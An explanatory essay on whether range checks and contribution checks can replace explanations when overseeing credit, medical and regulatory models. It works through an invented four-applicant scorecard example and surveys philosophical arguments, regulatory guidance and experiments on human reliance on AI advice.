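# Range and contribution checks as an alternative to explaining model decisions

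## What the two checks do, and what an explanation adds

Range checks and contribution checks are two ways of supervising a statistical or machine-learning model without explaining its decisions. A range check tests whether an input lies outside the data on which the developers built and tested the model. A contribution check tests whether, compared with past decisions, one part of the calculation had an unusually large effect on the result or the parts combined in an unusual pattern. Software can run both checks on every case and flag decisions that someone should hold or review.

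The alternative is to require an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker used particular inputs to reach a particular conclusion. The choice between checks and explanations comes up in insurance, medicine and the monitoring of language models. Consumer credit is a convenient place to start because lenders have used simple models for decades and US law has long required them to give reasons to the people they refuse.

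### Four applicants

The simplest credit model is a scorecard. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from 2007), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, describes how lenders build one. The modeller takes a sample, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications, and looks for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad. Each possible answer for a characteristic earns points. The lender adds up an applicant's points and grants credit only if the total reaches a cut-off.

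An invented lender uses a scorecard with five characteristics: card utilisation (the share of available card credit in use), recent inquiries (how often lenders have recently requested the applicant's credit file), late payments, account age and income. The average applicant scores 660 and the cut-off is 620. The table gives contributions instead of raw points. A contribution is the part of the output that belongs to one input, measured against a stated reference case, here the average applicant. If the average applicant earns 90 points for income and applicant B earns 150, B's income contributes +60. An applicant's score is 660 plus the five contributions.

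| Applicant | Card utilisation | Recent inquiries | Late payments | Account age | Income | Score | Decision | Dominance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −35 | −20 | −10 | +5 | +10 | 610 | Refusal, right | 44% |
| B | +5 | 0 | +5 | +10 | +60 | 740 | Approval, right | 75% |
| C | −15 | −10 | −25 | 0 | +5 | 615 | Refusal, wrong | 45% |
| D | −20 | −15 | −10 | −5 | +70 | 680 | Approval, wrong | 58% |

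B really does earn more than anyone in the training data. C's credit file contains another person's missed payment; with the correct file, late payments would contribute +5 and C would score 645. Someone typed D's income with an extra zero; with the correct figure, income would contribute 0 and D would score 610, the same as A. "Right" and "wrong" here refer to what the scorecard would give on correct data, not to whether the applicant would repay, which the lender cannot know when it decides.

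The lender's range check compares each of the five values with the lowest and highest in the training data. B fails on income. D does too, because points on this scorecard keep rising with income, so an income worth +70 must be higher than one worth +60. A and C pass.

The crudest range check compares values one at a time, so it can miss an unusual combination. An applicant with a high income, cards at their limit and a dozen recent inquiries might be within range on every line and still resemble nobody in the sample. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs markedly from the training data, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes such inputs as scenarios or classes that the model did not encounter in training. Range checks can also be applied inside a neural network. The method in *RangeAD* (2026) learns an interval for each neuron's activation from normal data,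 then checks whether a new input produces an activation outside it. For tabular data, the interval's borders are set at 1% quantiles, so a few ordinary values will fall outside by construction.

For the contribution check the lender needs a measure of "unusually heavily". One candidate is the dominance share, the size of the largest contribution divided by the sum of the sizes of all of them, ignoring signs:

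dominance share = max |cᵢ| / (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c₅|)

For D, the share is 70 / (20 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 70) = 70/120, or 58%. With five inputs, it can range from 20%, when all count equally, to 100%. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the same ratio for every input and call it "fractional contribution". They want explanations that people can understand, so they count a result that rests on a single input as the simplest kind, whereas the contribution check flags such a result for review.

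Suppose the lender looks at past decisions and sets the threshold at 50%. The contribution check then flags B and D and passes A and C, as the range check does. The pass on A and the flag on D are correct. B is a benign flag, because the decision turns out to be sound. C is a miss, a wrong decision that neither check flagged.

A check can be judged by its detection rate, the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound decisions it flags. Here both are one in two, the same as a coin toss would achieve, but the four cases were chosen to show one of each outcome, so they are no evidence about real checks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats all monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The cues it lists include alerts for anomalous behaviour and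 signs of mismatch between training and deployment.

The rates depend on the threshold. If the lender lowers it to 40%, the contribution check flags all four applicants. At 60% it flags only B and misses D's typing error, though the range check still stops D. A threshold between 44% and 45% would flag both wrong decisions and pass A, but nobody could have picked it without knowing which decisions were wrong. To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. *Epistemic Deep Learning* gives this as a common measure for out-of-distribution detection. However, such results usually measure how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong decisions, and by that measure the flag on B is a success.

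Some lenders already use a different trigger for review. The FDIC chapter mentions cut-off bands, which are ranges of scores within which a person takes a second look. A band from 610 to 630 would send A and C to a reviewer, whereas the two checks send B and D. Using all three would catch every error in the example, but a person would have to review every applicant.

The result of a contribution check also depends on the reference case, so the check is not fully defined until that case is stated. Bhatt and colleagues note that researchers disagree about what the baseline should be, with the mean of the training data as one option. Suppose the lender measured contributions against applicants who only just pass, and these applicants score 15, 10, 10, 5 and 0 points below the overall average on the five lines. C's contributions become 0, 0, −15, +5 and +5. The scorecard and C's score of 615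 are unchanged, but the dominance share is now 60%, so the check flags the case it missed before.

All this is easy on a scorecard because the points add up. For models whose inputs interact, practitioners often use Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. A lender can also monitor contributions across many applicants. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the distribution of contributions in new data with their distribution in the training data, which gives some warning that the population has changed before the lender knows how the loans turned out.

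### A flag, the principal reasons, a full explanation

A flag is the least detailed account of a decision that an overseer can get. It marks the case as unusual and, in good software, identifies the input that triggered it. B and D are both flagged for income, so a reviewer can't tell from the flag which is the high earner and which is the typing error, and has to ask for a payslip.

Principal reasons go further by identifying the few factors that counted most against an applicant. US lenders must state these reasons, or say how to obtain them, in the adverse action notice that follows a refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, accepts several ways of choosing them. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who scored at or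 just above the pass mark. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

The reasons for refusing A, measured against all applicants, are card utilisation, recent inquiries and late payments. For C, they are late payments, card utilisation and recent inquiries. So A, whom the lender was right to refuse, and C, who was refused because of a stranger's missed payment, could receive the same three phrases in a different order. The phrases are still more useful to C, who knows that none of their own payments was late. B and D got their loans, so neither receives a refusal notice, and D has little incentive to ask questions.

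A full explanation is an account of how the model got from this input to this output, complete enough to predict what would have changed the result. For a scorecard, the table of points and the cut-off are sufficient. A can work out that average card utilisation would have raised the score to 645, and C can see that five points decided the refusal. A counterfactual explanation supplies one such prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) says it should ideally identify the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced a different score. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither a counterfactual nor a list of principal reasons discloses the whole model, and that the two have different aims. Principal reasons work more like a justification for the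 decision, while a counterfactual gives practical guidance for the next application.

A large neural network has no short table of points, so a claim to have explained it needs testing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the explanation still predicts the output, which doesn't require examining the model's internals. An explanation can pass this test for some ranges of inputs and fail it for others. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on what financial supervisors should ask for, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) likewise expect supervisors judging whether a model is explainable to answer "yes, to a certain extent" more often than a plain yes or no.

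Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out alike. Principal reasons give only the main factors that counted against the applicant. A full explanation can answer all three questions. For instance, A and D both deserve 610, but D's recorded score is 70 points higher, and comparing the contributions to each score shows that income accounts for 60 of those points. A flag shows only whether this case or this calculation looks unlike earlier ones. A flag that names income partly identifies D's main factor, but it doesn't show what would have changed the decision.

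None of these accounts establishes whether the inputs are true. A full explanation of D's approval would accurately state that a very high income outweighed four below-average marks, and a reader with no payslip to compare might well be satisfied. This somewhat weakens the case for explanations, at least where the concern is bad data. Explanations are more useful in C's case, where neither check raised a flag but the notice identifies the entry in the file that needs checking.

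### What oversight is for

Whether an account is good enough depends on what the overseer wants to do with it. Overseers may want to stop wrong decisions, improve the model, detect discrimination, or let people contest decisions about themselves. Published lists of overseers' duties include many of these aims. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), for example, lists detecting malfunctions, flagging inaccurate outputs, recognising discriminatory ones, overriding or stopping the system, and calling in the developers who can change it.

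To stop a wrong decision, an overseer must step in on a single case before the lender pays out the money or sends the refusal. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and give the example of a radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report. The overseer's main difficulty is knowing which cases to open, and flags are designed to identify them.

Improving the model takes many cases and more time. Developers look for drift, compare predicted with actual defaults, then recalibrate or retrain. They could learn from a rising count of flags that the applicants have changed, but not which points on the scorecard are now wrong. US bank supervisors treat this work as part of model risk management, which is the validation, monitoring and governance they look for around a bank's models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives banks considerable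 choice of method. It mentions outlier analysis as one way to compare outputs with actual outcomes, and measures of interpretability as one way to judge whether a model's design is sound.

Discrimination can be hard to detect with either the checks or an explanation of a single decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that some subtle forms show up only in aggregate, for example in approval rates for men and women with other factors held equal. They add that a model can reconstruct a protected characteristic from other inputs even when that characteristic is left out of the data. A lender could refuse one group too often even if each decision had ordinary inputs and contributions.

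Contesting a decision is different again, because the person who has to act is outside the institution and sees only what the lender sends. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that recent AI policies ask firms to give customers simple explanations and channels for complaint and redress. There is also disagreement about what an explanation is for. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard an explanation is worth providing only if it helps someone prevent harm. Barocas and colleagues describe a second view, that procedural justice entitles a person to know which factors dominated a decision, whether or not the decision was right. On that view, the lender owes reasons to A as much as to C, however high the detection rate.

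Whether a flag can replace an explanation has to be judged separately for each of these purposes. For stopping wrong decisions, the answer depends largely on how often wrong decisions look like D's and how often they look like C's.

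## The case for relying on checks

Some philosophers and lawyers hold that an overseer often doesn't need an explanation. They argue that a model's good record justifies relying on it, as long as people use it on the kind of case the record covers. Range checks and contribution checks, which few of them discuss by name, are a way to keep to that condition. Some financial supervisors have considered a weaker version, in which a firm may go without a satisfactory explanation if it meets other conditions.

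### Trusting a record

The ethicist Alex John London made the argument for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, though its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors had good grounds for both prescriptions because patients improved. London adds that plausible theories have often lent support to treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. He thinks that where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, requiring a diagnostic model to be explainable may reduce its accuracy and bring little benefit. He would instead restrict the model's use to the specific tasks on which someone has tested its accuracy.

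The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a diagnostic model can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve different patients, whereas aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. London's restriction to tested tasks therefore matters more for models than for aspirin, and someone has to notice when a case falls outside those tasks.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give the position a theory in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Reliabilism, in the philosophy of knowledge, is the view that a belief has sufficient justification if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, even when the believer can't describe the process. Their version for software, computational reliabilism, names four kinds of evidence that a process is of this sort:

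- verification and validation, meaning tests that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which shows whether results hold up when assumptions or inputs vary;
- the history of successful and failed uses of similar systems;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against trying to explain how a model reaches its decisions. An explanation comes from some method, and a doctor needs a reason to trust that method too. If the reason is that the method has worked well before, the doctor is relying on a track record, and could have relied on the model's record instead. However, they do not think reliability settles what to do. Even if a finding that a lump is malignant is trustworthy, the doctor and patient still have to decide whether to operate.

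Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) starts from a different complaint, that people treat interpretability as a goal when it is a means to other goals. Krishnan argues that those goals can often be met without understanding the model's internals. Someone who wants to know whether a lender discriminates can compare outcomes between groups, and someone who wants to know whether a model is accurate can test it. Her argument doesn't justify dropping explanations in general, because it has to succeed for each purpose separately, and no test of accuracy will satisfy a person who wants reasons for their own sake.

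The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen criticize the explanations themselves in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). Analysts often explain a complex model after the fact, by fitting a simpler model that imitates it and reading the reasons off the simpler one. Suppose the two models agree on 95% of decisions. For one applicant in twenty, the simpler model gives reasons for a decision the original did not make, and for the rest, it may have reached the same decision in a different way. Babic and Cohen say that the explanation the public receives is not the explanation of the black box it was promised. This objection does not apply to a scorecard, because its table of points is the model.

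Financial supervisors know about these weaknesses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several in their paper on explainability: an explanation may misrepresent what the model did, change drastically after a small change in the input, or seem plausible when it is misleading. They also note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

This criticism is also a problem for contribution checks, because on a complex model the contributions usually come from Shapley values or a similar technique, the same tools that produce the doubtful explanations. Someone who distrusts those tools can still defend the check, but only by its results. Unlike an explanation, which has to be true to be useful to its reader, a check is useful if it flags wrong decisions more often than sound ones, even if the contributions behind it are only roughly right.

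### Envelopment

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, sets out what an overseer should know about a machine instead of the reasons for its decisions. The term "envelopment" comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space its arm can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had used the idea to explain why some robots succeed. A dishwasher works well because its designers built a closed box around a simple machine, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink would keep encountering unfamiliar objects and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate and scrub it. Robbins turns this explanation into a condition for when people may use machines whose reasoning they can't follow.

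Robbins says people need to know five things to build the envelope: the training data, the inputs, the function, the outputs and the boundaries. For a program that classifies moles, the training data are many pictures of moles, the input is one picture, the function is to classify the mole, and the output is "malignant" or "not malignant". The boundaries are the situations the program can be expected to encounter. Nobody knows how the program distinguishes between moles, but Robbins thinks this knowledge is unnecessary if the program outperforms dermatologists. The five items are still informative. For example, if most of the training pictures show fair skin, a clinic knows to test the program before using it on patients with darker skin, or to restrict it to the patients the data cover.

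Sometimes a narrow set of outputs makes the inputs unimportant. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only output legal moves, so it would play badly if given security-camera footage but could not hurt anyone. Robbins's more practical case is a program that checks emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest and outputs true or false. A correct alarm may save a life, a false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily, and a correct silence changes nothing. If the program misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than before the service had the program. An emergency service can therefore decide whether the risk is worth taking without knowing how the program detects the patterns. However, the claim about missed cardiac arrests assumes that operators stay as alert as they were before, which may not be true once they get used to the alarm.

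Robbins contrasts this with a robot that sees and talks to arriving patients and decides who goes first. It could receive so many different inputs that nobody could work out in advance how it might do harm. He concludes that if people can't build an envelope for a machine, or find it too costly, they shouldn't use the machine, and in 2019 he put driverless cars in that group. He accepted that his approach would also exclude general-purpose AI, but said such systems were not even on the horizon. That answer is much weaker now that firms use language models that accept almost any text. To envelop one, a firm would have to confine it to a narrow job.

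An envelope is a decision, made in advance, about where a machine may work. A range check tests whether each input falls within that boundary. Floridi's dishwasher doesn't need a range check because it works inside a closed box. A lender can't build a closed box, because loan applications arrive from the outside world, so it needs a range check.

Robbins is a leading defender of opaque machines, but he does not defend using them for credit decisions. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. People don't expect a colleague to be capable of explaining everything, only to explain the decisions that call for it. Robbins thinks a person refused a loan deserves an explanation because the refusal can seriously harm them, so he would not give that decision to a machine-learning system.

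Robbins also argues, in the "catch" of the title, that an explanation helps an overseer only if the overseer already knows which considerations are acceptable. Anyone who has that list, he says, could write the considerations into an ordinary program and has no use for machine learning. That conclusion seems hasty. A lender may know that late payments are an acceptable consideration and skin colour is not, and still need thousands of past accounts to find out how many points to deduct for a late payment. The scorecard is a model learned from data, yet it is easy to explain. Even so, under Robbins's division of labour, the outright case for checks covers mole pictures and emergency calls but not applicants.

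### The argument in steps

Put together, these positions amount to a short argument:

1. The model is reliable on cases of a known kind.
2. This case is of that kind.
3. The model processed it in the usual way.
4. So an overseer may rely on the output.

A range check supports premise 2, but how strongly depends on how well the lender has described the kind of applicant. Applicant B, the invented lender's high earner, belongs to several kinds at once: applicants in general, applicants with few recent inquiries, and applicants with very high incomes. The scorecard may be reliable for applicants in general but untested on those with very high incomes. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman raises this choice of range as a problem for reliabilists. B's flag means that premise 2 has failed for income. This removes one reason to rely on the approval, but it isn't evidence that the approval was wrong.

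The contribution check is meant to test premise 3, but on a scorecard that premise is nearly trivial. The software adds five numbers in the same way for everyone, so unless there is a bug, every applicant is processed in the usual way. The dominance share instead detects an unusual mixture of answers, which bears more on whether the case is of a known kind. The premise is more substantial for a large neural network, because different inputs can activate different parts of the network, and the model might reach a familiar-looking answer by a route it never took in testing. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to test the premise in such models.

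Neither check supports premise 1. A bank can establish reliability only by comparing the model's outputs with later outcomes, which takes months or years for loans. It also never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has the least evidence about the people with the most reason to complain. Reliability is also a rate, so a model that is right on 97% of ordinary applications still gets 300 wrong in every 10,000. All 300 may pass both checks because the applications are ordinary.

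The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the inputs are true. Applicant C's case satisfies all three premises as far as the lender's software can check, but the refusal was still wrong because C's file contained a stranger's missed payment. The range check did catch the extra zero in D's income, because an income ten times too high stands out. It would probably have missed the error if a clerk had typed 52,000 instead of 25,000.

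### Two places where people work this way

*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) describes a public body that has tried this approach, the Danish Business Authority. The authority has about 700 employees and keeps a register of some 809,000 companies, which file around 292,000 annual statements a year. It set up a machine-learning laboratory in 2017 to help with this workload. The researchers followed eight of the laboratory's projects, interviewing data scientists, managers and case workers between 2018 and 2020 and reading project records. The authority half funded one of the researchers, a doctoral student who spent about every other working day there. The researchers had not set out to study envelopment and noticed the resemblance to Robbins's proposal while sorting the interviews.

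One of the projects was a model that detects whether a document is signed. An outside evaluator gave it a photograph of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document. The laboratory then built a filter that removes any image that isn't a photograph or scan of a paper document. This filter is in effect a range check, and the laboratory saw the need for it only because the evaluator thought of trying the toy.

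Most of the other measures were less technical. The authority retrains its models at intervals, with case workers who know what has changed, instead of letting the models learn continuously from incoming data. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries and said that searching for bakeries no longer made sense because the same people had moved on to flowers or computers. Software for reading passports did badly on tilted photographs, so the laboratory rotated the images before accepting a result. Case workers can raise or lower the threshold of some models, or mute a model. A person verifies each decision suggested by a model that deals with customers.

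According to Asatiani and colleagues, these measures let the authority use neural networks that it might otherwise have had to avoid. With the signature model, for example, if a company asks why the authority rejected its document, the case worker can look at the page and answer that nobody signed it, without explaining the network. That works for signatures because a person can see the right answer in a few seconds, but nobody can look at a loan application and see whether the applicant will default. The evidence also comes from interviews and observation at one willing organisation, with no count of errors before and after. It shows that an office can run this way, but not how many mistakes the office avoided. The staff were also still interested in explanations. One team leader noted that a court would need only the human's decision, but still wanted to be able to explain the model's part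 in it.

Chemical regulation offers an older and more formal precedent. Regulators use statistical models to predict from a chemical's structure whether it is likely to be toxic, which spares laboratory tests, many of them on animals. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD agreed five principles for judging such models. A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect it predicts;
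2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, "if possible".

The domain of applicability is the set of chemicals for which the model's predictions have known reliability. Developers may define it by the ranges of the properties the model uses, by the structural fragments in the training chemicals, or by both. A chemical with an unfamiliar fragment is outside the domain even if its weight and solubility are ordinary. Under the fifth principle, developers should consider whether a known biological mechanism links the structure to the effect, and document it if so. The OECD's 2007 guidance states that the lack of a known mechanism does not rule a model out.

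In this field, a range check is required and an explanation of the mechanism is welcome but optional, which is close to what the defenders of checks want. But under the second principle, the calculation itself should also be open, and it would be hard to meet the intent of that principle with many large neural networks. In 2023 the OECD added principles for single predictions. An assessor should ask whether the input was correct, whether the chemical lay within the domain, whether the prediction was reliable and whether the result suited the regulatory purpose. The argument in steps omits the question of whether the input was correct.

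The practice is easier for chemicals than for credit because a regulator who doubts a flagged prediction can order a laboratory test, and because the prediction is about a molecule rather than a person who is owed reasons.

### Explainability waivers

In finance, the proposal closest to these practices is conditional. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues made it in a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, though the views in the paper are their own. They still start with explanation, and suggest that for decisions in critical activities, supervisors could require either an inherently explainable model or sufficiently informative techniques for explaining a black box, probably several at once.

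They then consider an exception. A supervisor could waive part of the requirement for a complex model that falls short of the standard, because a ban might stop banks and insurers from improving how they manage risk or serve customers. To qualify, the model must have only a limited explainability gap, which excludes models that nobody can explain at all, and it must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, traditional models. The supervisor must also consider how risky the use is, and the firm must apply sufficient safeguards.

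The condition on performance is the easiest to make precise. Elsewhere, the paper describes how a developer might justify a complex model by running simpler challenger models on the same cases, across scenarios with substantially different inputs, and showing how much the complex model improves on them. It also cites work by the Canadian bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that questions whether complex models always predict better. If an explainable model performs as well, there is no reason to waive the explanation requirement. The explainability gap is harder to measure, and the paper offers no scale for it.

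The safeguards cover more ground than the two checks do.

| Safeguard | What it involves | How it relates to the two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and repeatability tests | Frequent testing, also by third parties, of whether the model gives consistent results | Evidence for premise 1, which neither check supplies |
| Output monitoring | Watching whether outputs stay consistent as conditions vary | Mostly evidence for premise 1; the checks could add early warnings |
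| Data governance | Tighter control over the data that the model uses | Bears on whether inputs are true, which neither check tests |
| Human oversight | People who can review and overrule | The checks can tell them which cases to open |
| Circuit breakers | Software that halts the model in extreme or unexpected scenarios | A range check could be the trigger |
| Readiness to withdraw | Stopping a high-impact model as soon as a relevant flaw appears | Needs a fallback, which the checks do not provide |

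Of the safeguards in the paper, only the circuit breaker depends substantially on a range check. The paper treats contributions mainly as a way to explain a model, through Shapley-based methods, and not as a safeguard that would compensate for a weak explanation. A bank that installed only range and contribution checks would meet very little of what the paper calls for.

They are even more wary of models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. For these, they suggest a possible compromise: supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter floor under the results. A floor limits the damage from an error even if no one detects it, much as restricting AlphaGo to legal moves does.

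Insurance supervisors have published similar advice, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. If an AI system can't give enough confidence under new or unexpected conditions, the insurer should make sure that it fails safely or passes the case to a person. For very complex systems that nobody can explain to the desired level, insurers should add guardrails and human oversight and document them. But where the risks are high, or the tools for explaining the model are limited, insurers could consider a simpler model. Supervisors who take this view accept checks as a supplement, and as the risks rise they turn to simpler models at least as much as to more checking.

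### What US supervisors now say

US bank supervisors have loosened their guidance without choosing between checks and explanations. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly replaced the model risk guidance they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2 and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC told banks that failing to follow it would not bring supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

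In the new text, the Federal Reserve and its partners treat measures of interpretability as optional and offer comparison with other models as an alternative. A bank could apparently satisfy this part of the text by benchmarking a model that it can't explain.

The guidance's passages on monitoring deal with how a model performs as products, clients, data and markets change. Even its outlier analysis is done once outcomes are known, not on each application as it arrives. The closest it comes to envelopment is a warning that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty, and that a bank extending a model to a new use should consider further analysis and review its controls. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest controls such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Restrictions then substitute for evidence of reliability, which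 is the opposite of what London or Durán and Jongsma had in mind.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies leave banks to work out suitable controls using their general risk management. An American Banker opinion article, *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, welcomed the end of rules that did not fit language models but objected that the OCC had not replaced those rules. The article predicted that examiners would keep asking banks how they test and monitor such systems.

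The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its own examiners. It covers "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence, and includes credit decisions among the listed uses (OCC, 2026). The main idea is that control should increase with the consequences of failure, and that technical sophistication matters less. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and says it creates no new requirements.

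Much of the framework resembles Robbins's list. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Monitoring may include real-time observation and may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. A range check or a contribution check would fit this kind of monitoring, since both are meant to catch unusual cases that an average hides.

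Explainability is one of several factors in rating the risk of a use, along with the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how autonomously the system acts and how sensitive the data are. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or to notice that a bank is breaking the law. It does not offer monitoring as a substitute in those cases.

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, attacked the framework on 23 November. Its main complaint, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), was that the OCC had not addressed the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal could call its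 processes credible. A week earlier the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

LeFlore's question assumes that credibility requires an explanation, which London, and Durán and Jongsma, deny. They would answer that a bank can earn credibility with a tested record. LeFlore's demand for an explanation is harder to dismiss when it is made for the applicant, who has no access to that record and can't use it to find a stranger's missed payment in their own credit file.

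His colleague Phillip Basil said that the OCC's approach to risk management leaves out the principle that boards and senior managers bear ultimate responsibility for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Going by Morrison Foerster's summary, the first criticism is partly fair. The framework does mention boards and senior managers, but it says that they "may" assign responsibilities and name accountable executives. The second criticism has some support in the text, because the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category or require a separate risk appetite, and then suggests that a board may set one.

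The OCC does not appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to an answer is already in the framework, where the agency notes that the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations. Those include the duty under consumer credit law to tell applicants why they were refused, which applies regardless of what examiners choose to look at.

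## The case for requiring an explanation

Defenders of checks mostly judge a model by its results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts that standard and argues that it often favours explanation. In a bank or a hospital, someone usually reads the model's output and makes the decision, and someone else may later complain or try to repair the model, so the results depend on more than the model's accuracy. Other philosophers think that institutions owe people explanations even if the explanations prevent no mistakes.

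### How people use advice they can't check

Rules such as the EU's AI Act commonly require human oversight for high-risk uses, and institutions often meet that requirement by leaving the final decision to a person. The model's accuracy then carries over to the decisions only if that person follows good advice and overrules bad advice. Buijsman collects experiments in which people do this poorly.

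Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for each correct answer. After each judgement, they saw a model's verdict and could change their answer. Half saw only the verdict. The others also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against it. The researchers identified these words using LIME, a technique that approximates a complex model around a single case with a simpler one.

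| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched to the model's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to the model's answer when they were right and it was wrong | 28.1% | 30.6% |

Buijsman misreads the "verdict only" column as evidence that people ignored a much better adviser, citing the model's 86% accuracy and the 72% of disagreements in which participants kept their own answer. The model was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of those they showed. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. The 72% covers only the disagreements in which the participant was right, so keeping their answer was correct.

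The experiment supports him in a different way. People who saw only the verdict switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. When they also saw the highlighted words, the gap between the two rates grew to about eight percentage points. The effect is modest, since the increase in switching to right advice was only just significant (p = 0.05), and even with highlights, people did not do significantly better with the model than alone. Still, the benefit came from an after-the-fact explanation, which is the kind critics trust least.

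*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes the other experiment that Buijsman relies on heavily, which used professionals. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an OECD skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew the candidates' real scores. Some recruiters had no AI. The rest had a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and only the remaining 32 counted.

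Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. Using a system that was 75% accurate raised this by 3.1 points, while using one that was 85% accurate raised it by only 2.1. Unaided recruiters spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the less accurate system spent about ten seconds longer, and those with the more accurate system spent no longer than unaided recruiters. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people making less effort when they expect the machine to be right.

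The difference in effort is clear, but the one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p of about 0.5). On a second measure, which also counted how confident the recruiters were, the difference was borderline significant, and Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. The better system was right 85% of the time alone and about 74% with a recruiter in charge, so for simple predictions like these, Collins would instead remove the recruiter.

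Nobody in this experiment saw an explanation or a flag, so it shows a weakness in human oversight but not how to fix it. A defender of checks could propose letting the 85% system decide and calling in a recruiter only for flagged applications. That would work if the flags caught most of the system's mistakes.

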